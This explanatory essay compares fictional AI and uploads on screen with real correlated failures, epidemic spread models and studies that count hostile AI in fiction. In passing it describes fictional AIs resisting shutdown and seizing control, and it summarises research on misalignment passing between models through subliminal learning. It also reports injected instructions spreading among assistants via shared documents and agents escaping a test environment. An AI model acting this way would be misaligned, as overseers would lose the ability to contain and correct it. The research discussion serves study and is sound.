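"Seizing power" describes this better than "rebellion", because a rebel defies someone with a claim to his obedience, and Will has no owner and no orders. He could be called a rebel for building a private army outside the law and ignoring the government's authority, but a human warlord is a rebel in the same way, so this would have little to do with his being an upload. He may sincerely want to help his patients, but the lack of consent would be just as serious if he did. Viewers also have to decide whether he is still Will, and the ending bears on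 that question.

An upload can therefore become dangerous without being treated cruelly. Better working conditions might have prevented Chanda's attack on Prasad, but they wouldn't have changed what Will did.

### Hanson's hard-working uploads

The economist Robin Hanson expects almost the opposite of what the screenwriters show. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines emulated people, or "ems", who mostly accept a life of work. In his scenario, companies can copy any em as often as they like, so most ems descend from the few hundred people who are best at being ems. Competition pushes wages down to about the cost of the hardware. Typical ems run at about 1,000 times human speed and spend most of their waking hours working. Ordinary humans retire and live on their investments, much as Chanda promised.

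He argues that an employer who can copy workers can select a willing one and doesn't have to force a resentful one to work. If one engineer in 100,000 is both brilliant and happy to live this way, the employer only needs to find that engineer and can then run a million copies. Kidnapping Chanda would therefore be a bad business decision.

Hanson's objection to the usual plot is strong, but it depends on having many candidates to choose from. In *Pantheon*, Alliance has only a handful of test subjects and one excellent engineer, so the selection Hanson describes can't yet begin. Greta's copy is an exception for a different reason. The product works only if the copy knows Greta's habits, so the company can't replace her with someone more willing.

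Employers can also select only for what they can observe. An em that has learned to seem content will pass the same tests as one that is content, and a worker who is happy during a one-month trial may feel differently after 30 years, which take only 11 calendar days at 1,000 times human speed. Employers could restart ems from an early copy before they become discontented, though the ems might well see that as a reason to revolt. Hanson gives good grounds to expect fewer Chandas than television depicts, but he doesn't show that there would be none, and with millions of copies a small proportion could still be a lot of people. Even if the ems worked willingly, that wouldn't settle whether the arrangement was fair.

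### *Pantheon* as a story about AI take-off

Some viewers who worry about AI read *Pantheon* as a story about a fast take-off, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for governments to respond. They see the uploads as stand-ins for AI. A secret corporate project produces minds that outpace everyone, states race to get their own, and a few events during the crisis decide the outcome. One of these viewers compares Chanda to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that uses every available resource to make paperclips, except that Chanda's goal is to survive.

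The political half of that comparison works well. Governments in the series hide a fatal defect from their own uploads because admitting it might make them lose the race, and companies building AI could be tempted to do the same. Fast thinking, easy copying and access to networks matter whatever a mind is made from.

The usual argument for a fast take-off is that AI will improve its own design, and each improved version will make the next improvement sooner. In the first season, though, the uploads gain power mostly by getting into more systems and using more computing, which also makes them deteriorate faster. Their numbers grow because governments scan more people. Silverstein told Freethink that AI becoming self-aware and wiping us out was "a well-covered trope", and that he was more interested in how people and uploads would live together.

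Chanda's motives apply least to built AIs, because his anger, loneliness and love for his mother are human. Laurie makes this point in her message to the world, which Molinsky plays on his podcast: "We are you if you could burn a building to the ground". Language models are an awkward case among built AIs, because they learn from human writing and can produce convincing complaints about captivity whether or not they feel anything.

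The argument that a mind may resist shutdown to protect its goals applies to AI as well as to uploaded people, but uploaded people also have human motives. The crew of the USS Callister would accept deletion to escape Daly, whereas a machine that cared only about finishing its job would object to deletion but not to captivity. People who learn about AI from Chanda may wrongly conclude that treating a machine well makes it safe.

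## The hidden flaw that spreads through a network

Viewers can follow why Chanda turns on Alliance, because they have watched what his employer did to him. In many other stories the machines have no grievance at all. Something goes wrong in one of them and then in a great many, and the people in charge can't work out why in time. Characters tend to call the trouble a virus, but screenwriters use that word for three different things:

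- A shared flaw is one defect that many machines have because they have the same design, code or method of manufacture.
- A contagious flaw passes from one machine to another through contact or a network.
- A pushed change is something that a person with central control sends to every machine at once, like a software update.

One way to tell a shared flaw from a contagious flaw or a pushed change is to consider a machine that came off the same production line as the others but has since been kept in a locked room, connected to nothing. It will still develop a shared flaw, but it can't catch a contagious one or receive a pushed change. The characters need to know which kind they are facing, because unplugging the machines is a sensible response to contagion but useless against a defect they were all built with.

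### The flaw in *Pantheon*

Laurie Lowell, the first successful upload, starts to disintegrate in the fourth episode of *Pantheon*. The more processing power she uses, the faster her mind erodes. According to Lock, she takes David hostage because she thinks he planted the defect in her code, but he turns out to have it too. Lock says David has "a similar virus", while Ready Steady Cut's *Next Time On… Pantheon season 1, episode 5* (2022), a preview on the same website, uses the term "coding flaw".

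The defect in *Pantheon*'s uploads is better described as a flaw than an infection, because Stephen Holstrom, the founder of Logorhythms, knew about it before any working upload existed to spread it. He had himself cloned so that the clone could fix it, and the clone, Caspian Keyes, is 17 when the series begins. Uploads made by other organisations also have the defect. Ready Steady Cut's *Pantheon season 1, episode 7 recap* (2022) notes that Arkady Koslov, a hacker working for Russia, has it without knowing, and that his government considers him replaceable. David's group seeks out the other governments' uploads to warn them, which would be reckless if the group could infect them. The others don't believe the warning, and a fight breaks out.

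When Caspian finally examines the code, he decides the problem is how uploads handle memory, and Lock reports that he suggests rotating memories instead of deleting them. The writers don't explain much more, but a real version is easy to imagine. If the software's rule for how synapses change were slightly wrong, every second of simulated thought would add a small error, and every upload would drift, whoever the person had been. Scanning a wider variety of people wouldn't help, because the defect would be in the program that runs the uploads.

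A flaw of this kind also cancels the uploads' main advantage, their speed. Suppose an upload can withstand 100 years of its own thinking before it falls apart (the series gives no figure). At Chanda's working speed at Alliance, 86,400 times faster than a human's, it would last about ten hours.

### What a shared flaw does to the odds

Take 100 machines, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all of them fail on the same day is

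$$0.01^{100} = 10^{-200}$$

which nobody needs to plan for. If one flaw causes every failure, the chance is simply 1%. The average number of failures is one a day in both cases, so an accountant who looked only at averages would see no difference.

If 100 machines each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, at least one machine breaks on 63% of days ($1 - 0.99^{100}$) and the staff get plenty of practice at fixing them. If the failures come from a shared flaw, all the machines stop together on one day in 100, on average, and none fail on the other days. A long quiet period is therefore poor evidence that a fleet of identical machines is safe.

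A little sharing is enough to do most of the damage. Let $p$ be each machine's chance of failing and $\beta$ the fraction of that chance that comes from a common cause. Then

$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx \beta p$$

because the separate causes almost never coincide. If only 1% of the risk is common, the chance of total failure is one in 10,000, which is tiny beside 1% but still vastly larger than $10^{-200}$.

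It is hard to make programs that fail independently. Engineers have tried having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each answer. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. As *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts, the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers with the same training tend to misread the same instructions. Programs written by AI have the same problem, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a test on 224 problems in which a majority vote among five of them gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

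In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 language models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did the more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since certain wrong answers are more tempting than others.

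*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even closer agreement in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations probably overstate the problem, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Even so, *Pantheon* seems right on the main point, that several rival organisations can end up with the same defect.

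### Contagion in *Westworld* and *Terminator 3*

In Michael Crichton's film *Westworld* (1973), tourists pay $1,000 a day to live among lifelike robots in a Roman, medieval or Wild West resort. When the robots begin to break down, the chief supervisor tells a staff meeting that the failures seem to spread from one resort to the next like an infectious disease. A colleague finds it hard to believe that machines could have a disease. The supervisor answers that these are not ordinary machines, that other computers designed some of them, and that nobody knows exactly how they work.

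This was an unusual idea in 1973. Creeper, an experimental program that copied itself between research computers, was only about two years old. The film never confirms the supervisor's theory, though. Technicians repair the robots in a single underground workshop, where something could pass between them, but viewers don't see it happen. Robots of similar design that had been treated the same way might start failing within a few days of one another even if nothing passed between them. The staff could have tested the theory by isolating a few robots to see whether they failed too.

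In *Westworld*, the supervisors leave the park open and cut the power too late. The robots keep running on reserve power, while the electric doors trap the technicians in the control room, where they suffocate. Crichton later complained that everyone remembered Yul Brynner's murderous gunslinger, when the film was at least as much about whether to shut the resort down.

In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), a computer virus spreads through civilian networks and then military ones, and nobody can stop it. Officials press the general in charge of Skynet, a military AI, to connect it to every system so that it can clear the infection. He does, and Skynet takes control. It was behind the virus all along, and used it to persuade people to make the connection, which does the real damage. The heroes then look for a central computer to blow up and discover that there isn't one, because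 Skynet is running on ordinary machines all over the world.

The final season of *Upload* (2025) fits this pattern poorly because its plot has no hidden defect. The danger comes from an AI that turns hostile and takes over more and more systems, threatening first the digital resort and then everyone outside.

### When a fault spreads and when it dies out

Epidemiologists describe contagion with a number called $R$, the average number of others that each case infects. For machines it is roughly

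$$R = c \times t \times D$$

where $c$ is how many contacts a faulty machine has per hour, $t$ is the chance that a contact passes on the fault, and $D$ is how many hours go by before somebody fixes the machine or switches it off. A machine with ten contacts an hour, a 10% chance of passing on the fault each time and two hours of freedom gives $R = 2$. One faulty machine leads to two, then four, and after ten rounds to 1,024. If $R$ is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the fault dies out.

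Growth slows once most contacts are with machines that already have the fault. Suppose a share $z$ of all the machines ends up catching it. If contacts are random, an average machine receives $Rz$ infectious contacts over the whole outbreak, and its chance of receiving none is $e^{-Rz}$. The machines that received none are the ones that escaped, so $1 - z = e^{-Rz}$, or

$$z = 1 - e^{-Rz}$$

At $R = 2$ the solution is about 80%, which is the share of machines affected if a large outbreak occurs. Under the same assumptions, a fault that begins in a single machine has about a 20% chance of dying out early.

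Disconnection lowers $R$ because it removes contacts. If somebody cuts a fraction $d$ of the links at random, $R$ falls to $R(1-d)$. Starting from $R = 2$:

| Links cut | R | Share of machines that catch the fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 80% |
| 25% | 1.5 | 58% |
| 40% | 1.2 | 31% |
| 50% or more | 1 or less | Close to none |

Nobody has to cut every link, and later cuts help more than early ones. Acting sooner helps in the same way, by reducing $D$. The managers in Westworld do the opposite by keeping the park open.

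The formula assumes that any machine can meet any other, which is rarely true. *Epidemic reproduction numbers in spatial networks* (Ghadiri, Saramäki and Hiraoka, 2026) shows that $R$ is smaller when contacts are mostly local, because neighbouring cases share potential targets. The same fault can therefore have a high $R$ in one network and a low one in another.

The Morris worm is the classic real example. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the internet by exploiting holes in common Unix software and guessing passwords. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven the new copy kept running anyway, in case administrators had faked the sign of an existing one. Copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use. The usual estimate, which began as a rough guess, is that the worm reached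 6,000 of some 60,000 connected computers.

The worm spread fast among the machines it could infect, but it ran on only two families of computer, so most of the internet was immune. Putting 10% into the formula gives an $R$ of about 1.05, which wrongly suggests that the worm barely spread. When a contagious program depends on a shared flaw, mixing designs lowers $R$ in much the same way as cutting links.

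### Everyone wakes at once in *Humans*

*Humans* (2015–2018) is a television series about household robots called synths. Nearly all are unthinking appliances, but their inventor secretly gave a few of them code that makes them conscious. In the second season one of the conscious synths, Niska, releases the code, and other synths around the world begin to wake one at a time. At the end of the season Mattie Hawkins, a teenage programmer, releases a finished version, and every synth wakes at once. More than 100,000 people die in the upheaval. When the third season opens a year later, the public hates the conscious synths and manufacturers are selling a new, unconscious model.

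It would be odd to call this code a flaw, and the synths certainly wouldn't. Mattie isn't trying to hurt anybody. Much of the harm comes from the timing. Some synths that wake singly are dangerous, but each is a local emergency, whereas when they all wake together, nobody is free to do the work they have stopped doing.

The closest real event is the CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike sells a security program, Falcon, that runs deep inside the operating system to catch attackers. That morning it sent out a file that made the Windows version look for a twenty-first piece of data where there were only 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had failed by then, including computers that airlines, hospitals and banks relied on. The fault did not spread from one machine to another. Computers that were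 switched off during those 78 minutes were unaffected, like the machine in the locked room.

Sending an update out in stages is the standard protection. Suppose a company sends a bad update to 1% of its customers first, and has a 95% chance of noticing the problem before it sends the rest. The average share of machines that fail is then

$$0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99 \approx 6\%$$

when it would otherwise be 100%. CrowdStrike hadn't staged this kind of file and promised to do so afterwards. Mattie would have had a reason to refuse, because a slow release would have given frightened governments time to destroy the first synths to wake.

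### The ship without a network in *Battlestar Galactica*

The 2003 miniseries that began the remake of *Battlestar Galactica* opens with the Cylons nearly exterminating humanity. People built these machines and then fought a war against them. One Cylon, who looks human, has seduced the scientist Gaius Baltar and used his access to hide back doors in a navigation program that the fleet installs on its warships. When the Cylons attack, they use the back doors to switch the ships off, then shoot them while they are defenseless.

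*Galactica* survives. It is an old ship, about to become a museum, and its commander, William Adama, has never allowed anyone to network its computers. Old software protects the ship at least as well as this isolation does, although viewers usually remember the isolation. The attack relies on a shared flaw that the Cylons can trigger from a distance. The newest fighters on board have the navigation program and lose power in their first battle. The crew fight back in 40-year-old fighters from the museum display, which don't have the program.

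Isolation also makes more work for the crew, who do by hand, or on separate machines, what other ships do automatically. At the start of the second season, *Galactica* loses the rest of the fleet, and its separate computers would need many hours to work out where the fleet has gone. The officers link the computers for a few minutes, and a Cylon virus gets in. Remnants of the virus cause trouble several episodes later. One short connection is enough because the Cylons are constantly trying to get in, whereas in the $R$ calculation contacts happen at random.

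Isolating real computers caused another problem in 1988. Many sites disconnected from the network to keep the Morris worm out, so they couldn't receive the emails that explained how to remove it.

### Repairs, counter-viruses and blackouts

Repair is the obvious cure for a shared flaw, and the only one that helps if the flawed machines are people. In the second season of *Pantheon*, Caspian develops a repair that works on a copy of David. His employers immediately delete David, take the code and use it to bring back Holstrom. Later, the husband of an American upload points a gun at Caspian to get the repair for his wife. Holstrom's own stopgap is worse. He kills a Chinese upload, Zhong Shuchun, and uses her code to slow the decay in two others. The repair is so valuable because whoever controls it can choose which uploads live.

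The plot works better than the science here. Hot Set's *Tune In Or Tune Out* criticizes the writers for explaining the cure only "perfunctorily", with a reference to studies on how social connections prevent brain decay. Loneliness may well harm an upload, but that wouldn't explain why using more processing power makes the damage worse.

Counter-viruses go wrong more often on screen. In *Pantheon*, the US government responds to the uploads with Safe Surf, a program that hunts them through the internet. It kills the hostile ones and also Olivia Evans, a British upload who was fighting Holstrom. Twenty years later it has become conscious, and when somebody lets it loose, it starts killing humans. Skynet in *Terminator 3* is also a supposed counter-virus. *Battlestar Galactica* has a more successful one, which a captured Cylon sends to an attacking fleet, leaving the fleet's fighters drifting.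 To let her send it, the crew have to trust her with a direct connection to their ship.

A later episode of *Battlestar Galactica* applies the idea to minds that can move between bodies. When a Cylon dies, its memories pass to a new body, much as in *Altered Carbon*. The crew capture some Cylons dying of an infection and realise that if they kill the prisoners near the ship that receives the memories, the illness will travel too and could destroy the whole species. One officer thinks this would be genocide and kills the prisoners early, out of range. By the test of the locked room, this is a true contagious flaw, and it is so dangerous to the Cylons because their back-up system would spread it.

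Real counter-viruses have had mixed results. In the early 1970s, a program called Reaper moved from computer to computer deleting Creeper. In 2003, somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed the Blaster worm and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including Air Canada's. A program has to spread quickly to overtake a worm, and that speed was much of what made the worm harmful.

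By the end of *Transcendence*, the uploaded Will Caster's code is in computers everywhere and his microscopic machines are in the air and the rain, so a virus that kills him will also bring down everything that depends on the internet. His wife, Evelyn, agrees to carry the virus in her body and asks him to upload her. An attack on the laboratory wounds her and leaves him with only enough power to heal her or upload her with the virus. Their friend Max will die if Will doesn't upload it. Will knows what the virus will do and uploads Evelyn anyway. They die together, and the power goes out across the world.

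Will sacrifices everything to save a friend, which gives viewers who doubted that the upload was really him some reason to reconsider. It isn't proof, because a good enough imitation of Will would do the same. The film is also vague about the harm the virus did. It opens on the aftermath, with soldiers on the streets and a keyboard propping open a door, but it never shows how many patients died when the hospitals lost power. The virus destroys the network but not all of Will. He had put copper mesh over his garden to block radio signals, and in the last scene some of his machines, which were never connected to the network, are still working in the water under the mesh.

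### Traits that pass between language models

AI researchers have begun to find both shared and contagious flaws in language models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, noting that identical agents can react in step to the same information or pass errors along a network. It adds that identical agents may be bad at catching each other's mistakes.

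A strange case is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They gave one language model, the teacher, a preference for a particular animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers and trained a second model, the student, on them. The student often developed the same preference, although the numbers made no mention of animals. They found no such effect when the teacher and student started from different base models, which suggested that the two had to share one.

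Their explanation is that a model's habits all depend on the same internal weights, so changing the teacher's taste in animals also slightly changes which numbers it tends to produce. If a student starts with the same weights and learns to match those numbers, its weights will shift in roughly the same direction, and it picks up the taste too.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much a shared base matters. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every untreated comparison model, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% of students did so, and the median gain was 0.8 points. A few gains between different models were much larger, up to 61 points.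 A shared base therefore makes a model much more susceptible, but it isn't necessary.

They also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept only the overall frequencies, so 417, for example, still came up as often as before but in no particular order. This preserved 40–92% of the effect in one family of models, but only 5–36% in another. In the first family, at least, much of the effect comes from how often the teacher produces each number, which would be very hard to spot by reading the lists.

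It is less clear how much this matters outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. (LoRA is a training method that saves computation by leaving a model's weights unchanged and adding a small set of new ones.) In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, up from 9%, when it was given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only about 13% without them. The effect disappeared when they retrained all of the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it with full retraining, but in a model about a fortieth of the size. Some of their strongest results between different models also came after training so long that it damaged the students' language.

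A fondness for wolves is harmless, but *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment can also pass from teacher to student, even when the teacher only scores text the student has written. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar transfer in models that work with images, again between a teacher and a student with the same starting point.

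These traits spread only when a developer trains a new model on the output of a model that already has them. $R$ would therefore depend mostly on how often companies do this, and they can decide to do it less.

AI assistants that read each other's work are closer to what happens on screen. In simulated workplaces, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that malicious instructions could pass between assistants through documents their users shared. In the larger simulations, the instructions reached 60–80% of the assistants. If contacts were random, the formula would put $R$ at roughly 1.5 to 2. Blocking the assistants' access to outside services would remove the main route, as long as the block held. Such a block failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems.

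### What the screenwriters invent

Screenwriters exaggerate how many machines one fault can reach. On film, a virus can run on anything with a screen. The Morris worm could infect only particular kinds of computer. The faulty CrowdStrike file caused one of the largest computer failures in history, but it affected less than 1% of the world's Windows machines and no Macs. It was so disruptive because large organisations had bought the same product.

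These stories also turn breakdowns into attacks. The robots of *Westworld* malfunction by becoming skilled killers, when a random fault in a gunslinger would be far more likely to make it fall over. Nearly all possible faults in a complicated machine make it less capable. A fault that leaves every skill intact and changes only how the machine uses them is much more unusual. It could happen in a language model, where training can alter the model's aims without affecting its abilities, so the premise of *Westworld* is more plausible now than it was in 1973. That still wouldn't explain why all the robots malfunction at the same time.

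Most of these films also make the cure too quick. Somebody presses a key, and machines all over the world shut down or recover. CrowdStrike had a corrected file ready within 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't stay on long enough to download it. Technicians had to go from desk to desk, restarting each machine in safe mode and deleting the bad file by hand, which took some companies days.

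## How often screen AI is hostile

HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001*, is famous but not necessarily typical, and the same goes for Skynet and the *Westworld* gunslinger. Anyone who argues that films have taught the public to fear AI is also making a claim about what films contain, which can be checked by counting. The count matters especially for cultivation theory, which would predict that viewers trust AI if they saw mostly friendly portrayals.

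People often argue from examples instead. *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* (Duan, Ma’rof and Zaremohzzabieh, 2024) calls the malevolent machine a common stereotype and cites *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. The anthropologist Beth Singler says in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that "the big problem with AI in fiction is dystopia". These claims may be right, but frightening films could simply be easier to remember. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts mentioned *The Terminator* more often than any other film, followed by *2001*.

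### Sorting hopes, fears and types of machine

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted what they found into four pairs:

| Hope | Parallel fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
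| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: AI gives power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

Each hope turns into its matching fear when people lose control of the AI. In *Colossus*, the US government builds a computer to gain an advantage over its enemies (the hope of dominance) and then can't control it (the fear of uprising).

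Only the last of the four fears requires a hostile machine. In *WALL-E*, for example, robots cause obsolescence by being helpful. They do everything for the passengers on a spaceship, who have grown so helpless that they can barely walk.

The scheme doesn't show how common each fear is, though. It has four hopes and four fears because each hope is paired with a fear, and it could look the same if 290 of the 300 works were about uprisings.

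In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) counted machines instead of works. They consulted members of Japan's association of science fiction and fantasy writers, chose seven of them (six critics and a writer) as advisers, and selected 115 fictional AI systems. They described each system by nine characteristics and used statistical clustering to group similar systems into four types: human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles and equipment, and infrastructure.

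These types differed mainly in intelligence and humanity, so a killer and a companion can belong to the same type. Osawa and colleagues also chose the 115 AIs partly for their diversity. The sample is therefore useful for seeing what kinds of AI have been imagined, but it is a poor guide to which kinds are common, because selecting for variety tends to leave out repeated examples of the same kind, such as killer robots.

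### Bad decisions in SciFi-Benchmark

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, come closer to measuring bad behaviour. They had a language model list works in which an AI or robot makes an ethical or unethical decision, and recall the key moments in each. For every moment, the model described the dilemma, recorded what the machine did and invented alternative actions. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers from 824 works, 95 of them non-fiction.

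Three people then judged the answers to 51 of the questions. Where all three agreed, they approved of only 21.2% of the decisions the machines had made in the original works.

That figure is weak evidence about science fiction as a whole, because the 51 questions came from just six works: *2001*, *The Terminator*, *WALL-E*, *R.U.R.*, Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround" and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a non-fiction book about how advanced AI could go wrong. If each question has one original decision, there are at most 51 decisions, and the only fraction that rounds to 21.2% is 7 out of 33. Even if those 33 were a random sample of fiction, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 38%. They are not a random sample, and a different six works could have given a very different answer.

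The larger collection has other problems. The language model worked from memory, not from scripts, and some of the 824 titles are odd choices for a list about AI. They include the fantasy novel *A Wizard of Earthsea* and *Black Swan Green*, a novel about a schoolboy with a stammer. Daniel H. Wilson's novel *Robopocalypse* appears twice, once with its title misspelt. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that the model invents details, but argue that this doesn't matter much if the aim is to give AI systems difficult dilemmas. That seems fair, but the invented details do matter to anyone who wants to know what the stories contain.

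Sermanet and colleagues used a language model to label why fictional machines make bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works. The most common reasons were misinterpreting directives (14.8%) and utilitarian calculation (14.6%), while self-preservation accounted for 5.1% and lack of empathy for only 0.5%. If these figures are roughly right, the typical dangerous machine in fiction is mistaken about what people want or what is good for them, and seldom acts to save itself. But in one of the errors they report, the model described Skynet as attacking to protect the planet, when in the film it attacks because it sees people as a threat to itself. This turns self-preservation into utilitarian calculation, so if the model often makes this mistake, the 5.1% is too low.

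The raters also disapproved of much more than hostility. All three objected to a version of WALL-E that takes a boot apart to learn how a plant grew inside it, presumably because the plant might die. They also objected to the Terminator stealing clothes and a car.

Sermanet and colleagues contrast the 21.2% with the performance of a real model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which agreed with the raters on 79.4% of the answers, and on 95.8% when given a written list of principles to follow. The figures measure different things, because the fictional machines were choosing what to do, while Gemini was marking possible actions as acceptable or not and would have scored about 52% by guessing. The researchers also suggest that a broadly capable AI is unlikely to misread its orders as badly as the paperclip maximiser does. But a system can identify the answer people would approve of and still do something else,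 and the researchers list deception among the dangers they didn't test.

### Why the unit changes the answer

Suppose five films about AI come out in a year. One is a blockbuster about a murderous computer, with 50 million viewings. The other four are about friendly robots, with 2 million viewings each. Each film has three AI characters, and the murderous computer is the only hostile one in all five films. The blockbuster shows its AI characters making 20 decisions, 15 of them harmful. Each friendly film shows ten decisions, two of them harmful mistakes.

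| What is counted | Hostile or harmful | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI characters | 1 | 15 | 7% |
| Films | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Decisions | 23 | 60 | 38% |
| Viewings | 50 million | 58 million | 86% |

All four percentages are correct. For films and viewings, the difference comes from the weight that each film receives. Let $h_i$ be 1 if film $i$ is hostile and 0 if it isn't, and let $w_i$ be its weight. Then

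$$\text{hostile share} = \frac{\sum_i w_i h_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Setting every weight to 1 gives the share of films, and setting each film's weight to its number of viewings gives the share of viewings.

The right unit depends on the claim. A critic who says that screenwriters lack imagination should count films. Cultivation is about exposure, so a researcher testing it should count viewings and ideally know who watched, since 50 million viewings could be 50 million people watching once or 5 million watching ten times. None of these figures would help much with narrative transportation, where a single absorbing film may be enough to influence a viewer.

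Weighting films by audience size doesn't always make AI look more hostile. *WALL-E* earned far more at the box office than the original *Terminator*, even after adjusting for inflation. But *The Terminator* had several sequels, so the comparison also depends on whether a series counts as one work or many.

### Data, WALL-E and Samantha

Television makes the choice of unit matter even more, because a friendly machine can be on screen for years. Data, an android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994), serves on a starship for seven seasons and wants to become more human. When a scientist wants to take him apart for study in one episode, a hearing rules that he is not the property of Starfleet, the service he works for, and can refuse. Data has many times more screen time than HAL, but they count equally if the unit is the work.

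But coders may not agree that Data is a benign portrayal. Duan and colleagues cite him, along with HAL, as an example of a negative stereotype, the cold and emotionless AI. Data lacks emotions for most of the series, but he is loyal, curious and kind to his cat. Treating him as a negative portrayal confuses whether a machine has feelings with whether it is dangerous. Lore, an earlier android in the series by the same maker, has emotions and is a murderer.

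*WALL-E* likewise has both a friendly machine and a hostile one. The hero is a rubbish-collecting robot who finds a plant on an abandoned Earth, and the villain is a spaceship's autopilot, which tries to destroy the plant so that the passengers won't go home. The autopilot is following a secret order that a human gave it centuries earlier. A researcher who gives each film a single label has to ignore one of the two machines, and most people would probably remember the hero.

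*Her* (2013) has no villain. Theodore, a lonely man, falls in love with Samantha, the AI that runs his computer. He learns that she is talking to thousands of other people at the same time, and eventually she and the other AIs leave. Nobody dies, and Theodore seems better for having known her. Yet *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots*, a research review, groups her with Ava from *Ex Machina* (2014) among artificial women who seek independence by leaving a man or killing him. That grouping makes sense in a study of gender, but using it to measure hostility would treat a break-up and a murder as the same thing.

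### Who makes the machines, and where

*Who Makes AI?* (2023), by Cave, Dihal, Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney, examines the scientists who build AI in popular films and finds that the great majority are men. The scientists' gender doesn't show whether their machines are hostile. Singler says that most stories about AI are written by and for young white men, and that this influences AI researchers, but a count of fictional scientists can't test either claim.

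The figures on where films come from are firmer, but they are weak evidence of how films portray AI. For *The Pygmalion effect in AI*, Mateo Sanguino (2026) searched the film database IMDb for the keyword "artificial intelligence" and kept 415 films in which AI was central. North America was involved in 66% of them, Europe in 23% and Asia in 18%. The shares total more than 100%, presumably because some films are co-productions. A worldwide count of hostile AI would therefore mostly describe American films. He also counted words in the films' titles and plot summaries, where "family" appeared 46 times and "war" 20. But a machine can threaten a family or help to end a war, so those counts don't show much about whether the AI is hostile.

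In their edited collection *Imagining AI*, Cave and Dihal (2023) hold that cultures picture intelligent machines in very different ways, depending on their religious, literary and cinematic traditions, although Hollywood dominates perceptions in the English-speaking West and beyond. The contrast often drawn between Japan's friendly Astro Boy and America's Terminator compares only two famous characters, and America also made *WALL-E*, which has a friendly robot hero. To measure a difference between the countries, researchers would have to select films the same way in both and code them all by the same rules.

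### Victims that kill

Rules for deciding which films count as hostile are harder to write than they sound. Mateo Sanguino's table of the main AI films lists 22, from *Metropolis* to *The Creator* (2023). Under a strict rule, a film might count as hostile only if a machine sets out, on its own initiative, to kill people or rule them. Seven of the 22 films (32%) meet that rule: *2001*, *Colossus*, *Demon Seed*, *The Terminator*, *The Matrix*, *I, Robot* and *Eagle Eye*.

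A looser rule might count any artificial mind that kills people or puts them in serious danger. It would add at least *Metropolis*, where the robot acts on human orders, *WarGames*, where the computer doesn't know it is doing harm, and *Transcendence*, where the mind is an upload. It would also add *Blade Runner* and *Ex Machina*, where the killers are also victims. The total would then be 12 of the 22, or 55%. Two of the 22 arguably don't belong in the table. *Alraune* (1952) is about a woman conceived by artificial insemination, and the police in *Minority Report* (2002) rely on three human psychics.

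Ava in *Ex Machina* shows why no rule for classifying AI characters as hostile will satisfy everyone. Her maker, Nathan, keeps her locked up and intends to replace her with a newer model. She kills him while escaping, which many viewers would excuse. But she also leaves Caleb, who helped her, trapped in the building, apparently to die. A coder who asks only whether the AI kills will class her as hostile, along with the Terminator. One who asks who started the conflict will see her as an escaping prisoner, but will then have trouble accounting for what she does to Caleb.

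Using several coders helps only if they agree by more than chance. Suppose two people each call 70% of films hostile, but at random. They will still agree on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of them. If two real coders with the same habits agree on 80%, they have covered about half the distance between chance and perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52$$

Sermanet and colleagues based their main results on the 189 of 264 answers on which all three raters agreed. They acknowledge that this probably favours the easier cases. Sympathetic characters who kill are likely to be among the harder ones.

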